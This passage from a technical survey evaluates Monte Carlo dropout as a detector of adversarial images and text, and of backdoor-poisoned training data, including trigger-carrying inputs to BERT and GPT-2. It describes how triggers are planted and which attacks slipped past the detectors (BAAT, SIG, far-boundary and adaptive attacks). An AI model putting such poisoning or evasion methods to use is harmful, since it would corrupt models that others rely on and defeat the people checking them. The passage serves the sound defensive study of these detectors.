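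Even the modest success of mutual information came from coding errors. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found three in the code behind the cats-and-dogs figures. Information leaked between the test images in a batch, the program cropped the noisy images wrongly, and it applied the softmax function twice. As a result, the network accepted the noisy images and rejected both the clean and the adversarial ones, which made detection look better than it was. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and disagreement had no advantage over total uncertainty. The cats-and-dogs figures are therefore not evidence that dropout disagreement detects attacks. The errors don't affect the limit that entropy places on mutual information, which is a mathematical fact.

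Feng and colleagues also trained their own dropout networks. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. On this scale, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst one 12.5%.

| Data | One-step attack | PGD on the label only | PGD on the label, then on uncertainty |
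|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST (items of clothing) | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

The detector works well against the one-step attack, which helps explain why early studies that relied on this attack were optimistic. Against ordinary PGD, the detector does much worse than random, even though the attack isn't adapted to it. These scores use the entropy of the mean prediction, so they test dropout disagreement only indirectly. When this entropy is low, mutual information, which measures disagreement, must also be low, but it could still be higher on adversarial images than on clean ones.

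Feng and colleagues also cite a proof that a reliable detector of adversarial inputs could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, although this would take an impractical amount of computation. A claim to have solved detection therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have solved robustness.

### Adversarial text far from the boundary

Attacks on text usually replace words or characters one at a time and stop as soon as the label changes. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that detectors depended on this early stopping, since the adversarial texts they caught mostly had a small gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Yin and colleagues therefore let the attacks continue until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one task. Human raters judged that these far-boundary texts kept the original meaning about as well as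 the ordinary adversarial ones.

The detector ADDMU combines two measures. The first is the variance between ten dropout passes at a rate of 0.2. The second is how far the probability of the original label falls below 1, on average, when random words in the input are masked and dropout is off. For each measure, ADDMU finds the share of clean texts with a value at least as high as the input's. It then multiplies the two shares and flags the input as suspicious if the product is small. For example, if 5% of clean texts have at least as high a value on the first measure and 10% on the second, the product is 0.005.

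The table shows the share of adversarial film reviews that each of three detectors caught when it raised false alarms on 10% of clean reviews. The attack, TextFooler, targeted BERT by replacing words with near-synonyms.

| Detector | Ordinary attack | Far-boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 64.0% | 31.2% |
| Density of the network's features | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% |

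The far-boundary attack halved the detection rates of the first two methods but hardly affected ADDMU. A detector that replaces rare words with common ones did almost as well as ADDMU, at 61.8%. Yin and colleagues are mistaken in describing the earlier methods as worse than random guessing on far-boundary texts, because a random detector would catch 10% of the attacks at this false-alarm rate, and the density method kept an AUROC of 81.5%.

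The contribution of dropout varied between tasks. Dropout variance alone detected 82.0% of ordinary TextFooler attacks against a news-topic classifier, compared with 95.2% for the softmax probability and 98.9% for the masked words. On sentence pairs, dropout variance detected 65.1%, compared with 56.7% for softmax and 59.6% for masked words. The combination detected the most on both tasks, at 99.2% and 68.9%.

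Some of ADDMU's misses should not count as failures, because the attack had changed the text's actual sentiment. In one set of film reviews under a different attack, human raters thought that 60% of the undetected texts had changed sentiment, compared with 14% of the detected ones. In one undetected review, the attack had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", so a classifier would be right to label it negative.

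A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high for practical use. If one review in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector flags roughly 170 genuine reviews for every adversarial one it catches. Carlini and Wagner had recommended reporting detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. More importantly, the far-boundary attacks raise the probability of the wrong label without accounting for dropout variance or masked words, so ADDMU's results don't show how well it would detect an adaptive attack.

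### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty rather than its label. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a doctor who checks a program's outline of a tumour more carefully when the program is uncertain. An attacker could raise the uncertainty on every scan to overload the doctor with unnecessary work, or lower it to hide the scans that need attention.

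Ledda and colleagues tested the second kind of attack on Monte Carlo dropout itself, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The attack reduced the variance between passes to around 0.0001 without lowering accuracy. The variance between the members of a five-network deep ensemble started at a similar level and fell to around 0.000001. This is surprising because ensembles generally detected errors and unfamiliar images better than dropout did. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be more robust.

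In another test, they mixed familiar CIFAR-10 images with images from CIFAR-100, which contains different classes. Without an attack, both methods tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the attack on the unfamiliar images grew stronger, the methods began to reject the familiar ones instead. Dropout held up best of the methods compared, but none was robust. Feng and colleagues found the same reversal when a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject images of house numbers. An attack on those images reduced the network's score from 77.5% to 15.3%, on a scale from 12.5% to 87.5%.

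*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), a follow-up to work by Ledda and colleagues, describes that work as the only previous research on attacks against epistemic uncertainty. This description omits Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack, which had to reduce dropout variance to escape detection.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed more general methods that can push a model's whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker chooses. They attacked a small Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST digits, trying to raise its entropy on digits and lower it on images of letters. Small changes to the images nearly erased the difference in entropy between digits and letters, although raising entropy was easier than lowering it. That makes sense, because an image only has to reach a nearby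 decision boundary for a confident prediction to become uncertain, but must move well away from every boundary for an uncertain one to become confident. If dropout behaves similarly, false alarms would be easier to cause than missed attacks. However, this network used a different form of variational inference, and entropy reflects more than disagreement between passes.

### A detector for landmines

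Some applied papers still present dropout uncertainty as a warning of attacks without testing it against adaptive ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image network on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They placed dropout at a rate of 0.1 before the last layer and ran 100 passes.

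For one picture of a grenade, the uncertainty was 0.222 without an attack and between 0.278 and 0.555 under one-step attacks of increasing size. Two PGD attacks raised it to 2.454 and 5.614. All the attacks changed the label. But a noisy training picture that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch any of the one-step attacks would have flagged that harmless picture too.

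The scale of these numbers is also a problem. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so Lekhak and colleagues presumably measured the variance of the raw scores. That variance grows with the square of the scores, and PGD can make the scores of a wrong class very large. The uncertainty could therefore have risen 25-fold even if every pass gave the same wrong label. They don't report how often the label changed between passes, which would settle this, or the detection and false-alarm rates over the whole test set. They acknowledge that the method may not work against all attacks and needs testing on real data.

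### Ranking models by robustness

A detector can help an engineer check a single photograph, but it can't show which of two classifiers would keep more of its accuracy under attack, because it compares images within one network. An engineer choosing between classifiers would like to learn this from dropout passes over clean images.

The nearest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of ordinary networks under PGD attack with that of dropout networks whose predictions were averaged over 100 passes. On CIFAR-10, the dropout network was 4.2% accurate and the ordinary one 4.7%. With a smaller network, the figures were 0.5% and 1.1% on MNIST, and 5.4% and 8.0% on FashionMNIST. Averaging dropout passes thus gave no protection. However, the experiments compared prediction with and without dropout, not networks with more and less disagreement. Almost all the networks also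 failed almost completely, so robustness varied too little for disagreement to predict it.

A proper test of whether disagreement indicates fragility needs networks that differ widely in robustness, such as those that Vivek and Babu trained on CIFAR-10. Their network trained on PGD perturbations was far more robust than their ordinary one, but it made almost three times as many errors on clean images. If disagreement on clean images rises with the error rate on those images, it would be higher in the more robust network, and an engineer who chose the network with less disagreement would pick the one that is easier to attack.

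Whether this happens has to be tested, and the result could depend on how the networks became robust. The comparison would have to use the same architecture, dropout rate and masked layers, and count flips in the predicted label, since adversarial training may also change the scale of the scores. It would also need several networks with similar clean accuracy but different accuracy under attack, because otherwise a correlation in either direction might only reflect how many errors the networks make on clean inputs.

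## Backdoored models, where low disagreement is the warning

Suppose an attacker adds a small checkerboard to the corner of some dog photographs in a training set and labels them "wolf". A classifier trained on this set recognises ordinary dogs but labels any dog with the checkerboard a wolf. With dropout on, ten passes over a marked photograph may all give "wolf", while ten passes over an ordinary dog photograph may give different labels. An engineer who treats disagreement as a sign of fragility would then trust the label for the marked photograph more than the label for the ordinary one.

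*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual reading of dropout disagreement. Its method, prediction shift backdoor detection, looks for poisoned training images by flagging those whose predictions change unusually little under dropout. An engineer could then remove the flagged images and train a new network on the rest.

### Dropout variance over 100 epochs

Li and colleagues first tried ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. They expected a network's predictions to vary least on poisoned images, because a trigger is easy to learn, and most on clean images it had not trained on. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For the model from each epoch, they measured the standard deviation of the highest class probability across passes.

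With BadNets, an attack that stamps a checkerboard on the image, predictions varied much less between dropout passes for poisoned images than for clean ones, and the gap became steady later in training. With WaNet, which slightly warps the image, predictions for poisoned images sometimes varied as much as those for clean ones, or more. With Adaptive-Blend, which faintly overlays another picture on 1% of the images, predictions varied slightly more for poisoned images than for clean training images. WaNet and Adaptive-Blend put the trigger on some images without changing their labels, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's target class.

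The standard deviation measures only how much the passes differ from each other, which may be part of the problem. Suppose a clean photograph has a probability of 0.95 for "dog" with dropout off, and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in three passes. All three passes are far below the original probability, but their standard deviation is only 0.04. If a marked photograph has a probability of 0.99 for "wolf" with dropout off, and 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99 in three passes, the standard deviation is 0.06, so by this measure the marked photograph is less stable.

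### Measuring the shift from the full model

PSBD compares the passes with the full model instead. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data without dropout.
2. Turn dropout on and measure the average flip rate at several dropout rates, for the suspect data and for a set of clean validation images. Choose a dropout rate at which about 80% of passes flip the label of a clean validation image, and at which the two sets differ most.
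3. For each training image, calculate the prediction shift uncertainty, which is the average fall in the probability of the full model's predicted class *c*:

$$U = q_{0,c} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_{t,c},$$

where $q_{0,c}$ is the probability with dropout off and $q_{t,c}$ is the probability in pass *t*.

4. Flag every training image whose value is below the 25th percentile of the clean validation images.

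In the example, *U* is 0.85 for the clean photograph and 0.06 for the marked one. The second condition in step 2 works because the average flip rate of the suspect data falls when poisoned images keep their labels.

The validation images need no labels, but they must be free of triggers. Li and colleagues used a validation set 5% the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

PSBD uses very high dropout rates. For one CIFAR-10 network the rate was 0.7, with dropout in every residual block, although the network had never trained with dropout. The Bayesian argument therefore doesn't apply. The masks damage the network so much that it mislabels most clean images, and PSBD searches for the images that keep their labels.

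### Results for seven attacks

Li and colleagues tested PSBD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and on Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). The table gives averages over seven attacks. Adaptive-Blend always poisoned only 1% or 2% of the images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images flagged, 10% poisoning | Clean images flagged, 10% poisoning | Poisoned images flagged, 5% poisoning | Clean images flagged, 5% poisoning |
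|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% | 97.3% | 15.2% |
| GTSRB | 95.5% | 19.2% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% | 93.9% | 12.6% |

On CIFAR-10, PSBD caught all the WaNet images and 98.2% of the Adaptive-Blend images, the two kinds that dropout variance had failed to separate. Each of the six older detectors in the comparison missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one CIFAR-10 attack. PSBD's lowest detection rate on any dataset was 83.9%.

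PSBD also produces many false alarms. At its average rates, it would remove 4,970 poisoned images and 6,120 clean ones from a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 poisoned images and 45,000 clean ones. Some false alarms are inevitable because the threshold is set so that a quarter of the clean validation images fall below it. A smaller share of the clean training images falls below it, probably because the network is more confident about images it has trained on, so dropout can lower their probabilities by more. PSBD does not check whether the data contain any poison, so it would also remove images from a clean training set.

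### The neuron-bias explanation

In the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all the clean images that flipped moved to the attacker's class. Li and colleagues attribute this to "neuron bias". During training, some paths through the network come to favour particular classes, and a trigger creates an especially strong path to the attacker's class. When dropout removes the features that identify a dog, the network falls back on the favoured class. The path from the trigger is strong enough to survive the masks, so marked images keep their label. (A lopsided shift does not itself reveal a backdoor. In a network trained on clean data, about 60% of the flips also went to a single class.)

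As evidence, Li and colleagues compared the outputs of the last convolutional layer for a clean image and the same image with a BadNets trigger. The two sets of outputs had little in common with dropout off but were almost identical with dropout on. A similar comparison for WaNet gave the same pattern.

These feature maps show that heavy dropout removes most of the difference between the two versions of an image. But we would expect this if both versions end up in the attacker's class, whatever the reason. The comparison does not identify the units that carry the trigger or test what happens without them. It also counts two non-zero values as matching if they differ by no more than 1, however large they are.

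The maps also fit a simpler explanation, that heavy dropout pushes almost every image into the attacker's class. A marked image would then keep its label even after the masks had destroyed all trace of the trigger, because the model had already put it in that class. Genuine images of the attacker's class would keep their label too, and so look poisoned. They make up about a tenth of the clean images in CIFAR-10, where PSBD's false-alarm rates ranged from 10.4% to 18.4%, so they could account for many of the false alarms. Li and colleagues don't break down the false alarms by class.

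The Tiny ImageNet results are better evidence that the trigger survives. Because clean images mostly moved to classes other than the attacker's, a general drift towards that class can't explain why images with the trigger kept the attacker's label.

Earlier work supports part of the neuron-bias account. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for small changes to a network's units that would most harm its performance on clean images. When the changes were limited to the same size, two backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of their errors put images in the attacker's class. Wu and Wang explain this differently, however. They argue that the units that respond to the trigger are almost inactive on clean images, and that the changes activate them.

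They also found that removing the most sensitive units nearly eliminated the backdoor. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which Li and colleagues also tested, this reduced the attack's success rate from 99.97% to 0.45% and accuracy on clean images from 93.7% to 90.2%. A backdoor that persists under random masks can therefore still be easy to disable by masking the units it depends on.

### Redundant evidence can be wrong

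The network with 100 units shows how a trigger can survive heavy masking. An ordinary dog photograph scores 0.8, where a positive score means "dog". Suppose adding a trigger to the photograph activates 50 more units, each of which subtracts 0.1. The score becomes −4.2, and the label changes to "wolf". At a dropout rate of 0.7, the standard deviation between passes is about 1.5 for the ordinary photograph and 1.9 for the photograph with the trigger. About 30% of passes flip the label of the ordinary photograph, but only about 1% do so for the one with the trigger.

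If the trigger instead acted through five units that each subtract 1, the full model's score would still be −4.2, but about 13% of dropout passes would flip the label. The trigger's effect is most stable when it acts through many units.

If the 50 units responded to the muzzle and ears of a real wolf instead, the passes would look exactly the same. Stability under random masks shows that the evidence behind a label is redundant, so the network can lose much of it and still give the same answer, but the evidence may still be wrong. PSBD can use this stability to find poisoned images only if triggers are more redundant than ordinary features, which depends on the attack.

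### An independent test

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared PSBD with their own detector, using ResNet-18 and up to 12 attacks per dataset, mostly with 1% to 5% of the images poisoned. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images that PSBD flagged, then the share of clean images it flagged.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 11.3% | 100% / 1.0% | 93.8% / 11.5% |
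| WaNet | 99.0% / 22.7% | 56.4% / 8.1% | 4.3% / 2.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 90.4% / 21.5% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
| BAAT | 0.2% / 26.4% | 0% / 1.6% | 0.4% / 2.8% |
| Average of all attacks | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |

Yang and colleagues reproduced the original results for BadNets on all three datasets and for most attacks on CIFAR-10, but not for WaNet and Adaptive-Blend on Tiny ImageNet, where Li and colleagues had caught about 95% of the poisoned images. This is probably because Yang and colleagues poisoned far fewer images, 1% instead of 10% for WaNet and 0.3% instead of 2% for Adaptive-Blend. With fewer examples, the network may learn a less redundant response to the trigger. Yang and colleagues had 6,000 clean validation images for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 5,000 in the original study, so a shortage of these images doesn't explain the difference.

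The strict threshold may also have contributed to the failures on CIFAR-100. A quarter of the clean validation images fall below it by design, but in several of the attacks only about 1% of the clean training images did. A looser threshold might have caught more of the poisoned images, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

PSBD's worst failures on CIFAR-10 were against the BAAT, SIG (2.6%) and COMBAT (14.1%) attacks. In all three, the attacker adds triggers only to images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. PSBD flagged a smaller share of these poisoned images than of clean ones, so the model's predictions were less stable on the poisoned images, the reverse of what the method assumes.

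It did catch 95.8% of the images from Label-Consistent, a fourth attack that leaves the labels correct. That attack also uses adversarial perturbations to suppress an image's ordinary features, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. With the other three attacks, the network can learn partly from the ordinary features, so it may never develop a redundant response to the trigger.

### Attackers who know about PSBD

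Li and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that added the prediction shift uncertainty to the training loss, so that clean images would shift less and be harder to tell from poisoned ones. With three weights on this term, PSBD still caught 96.7% to 100% of BadNets and WaNet images on CIFAR-10, with false-alarm rates of 11.4% to 15.7%. In the altered networks, it selected a dropout rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7, which restored the difference between clean and poisoned images.

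This result is encouraging, but the test is limited. The attacker controls the training loss, which PSBD's threat model rules out, and applies the extra term in only one of every 50 training steps. A more natural adaptive attack would change the data instead, using a trigger that the network learns less redundantly. Some of the attacks that Yang and colleagues used escaped PSBD almost completely, even though they were not designed to defeat it. The dropout detector for adversarial inputs also withstood Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, but it failed against their second.

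### Text models

Li and colleagues leave text to future work, but two other studies found a similar stability in texts with triggers. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced a random 10% of the words in each text and measured how much the text's probability fell under an ordinary language model such as GPT-2. The probability fell less for texts with triggers than for clean ones. This can't show how a poisoned model uses the trigger, because the method never runs the poisoned model. Texts with triggers may be odd to begin with, so random replacements lower their probability less.

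Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) came closer to a dropout test in *BDMMT*. They made 100 randomly altered copies of a backdoored BERT model and trained a detector on how much each text's predicted probability changed between the original and the copies. One kind of alteration blocked the outputs of 3% to 7% of the units, much like a dropout mask. With this alteration, the detector caught all the texts whose triggers were altered characters and about 97% of those whose triggers were sentences, but only 35% to 60% of those whose triggers were words.

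Wei and colleagues explain the stability differently from Li and colleagues. They argue that a few units carry the trigger while many carry the evidence in a clean text, so a random change usually misses the trigger's units. This explanation works for light masking. If a trigger needs five particular units, all five survive a dropout rate of 0.05 in 77% of passes. At the rate of 0.7 that PSBD used, all five would survive in only about one pass in 400. If any one of the five were enough, the trigger would survive in 83% of passes even at 0.7. Running the same poisoned model at both low and high dropout rates would therefore help show whether the trigger survives because its units are redundant or because dropout usually misses them.
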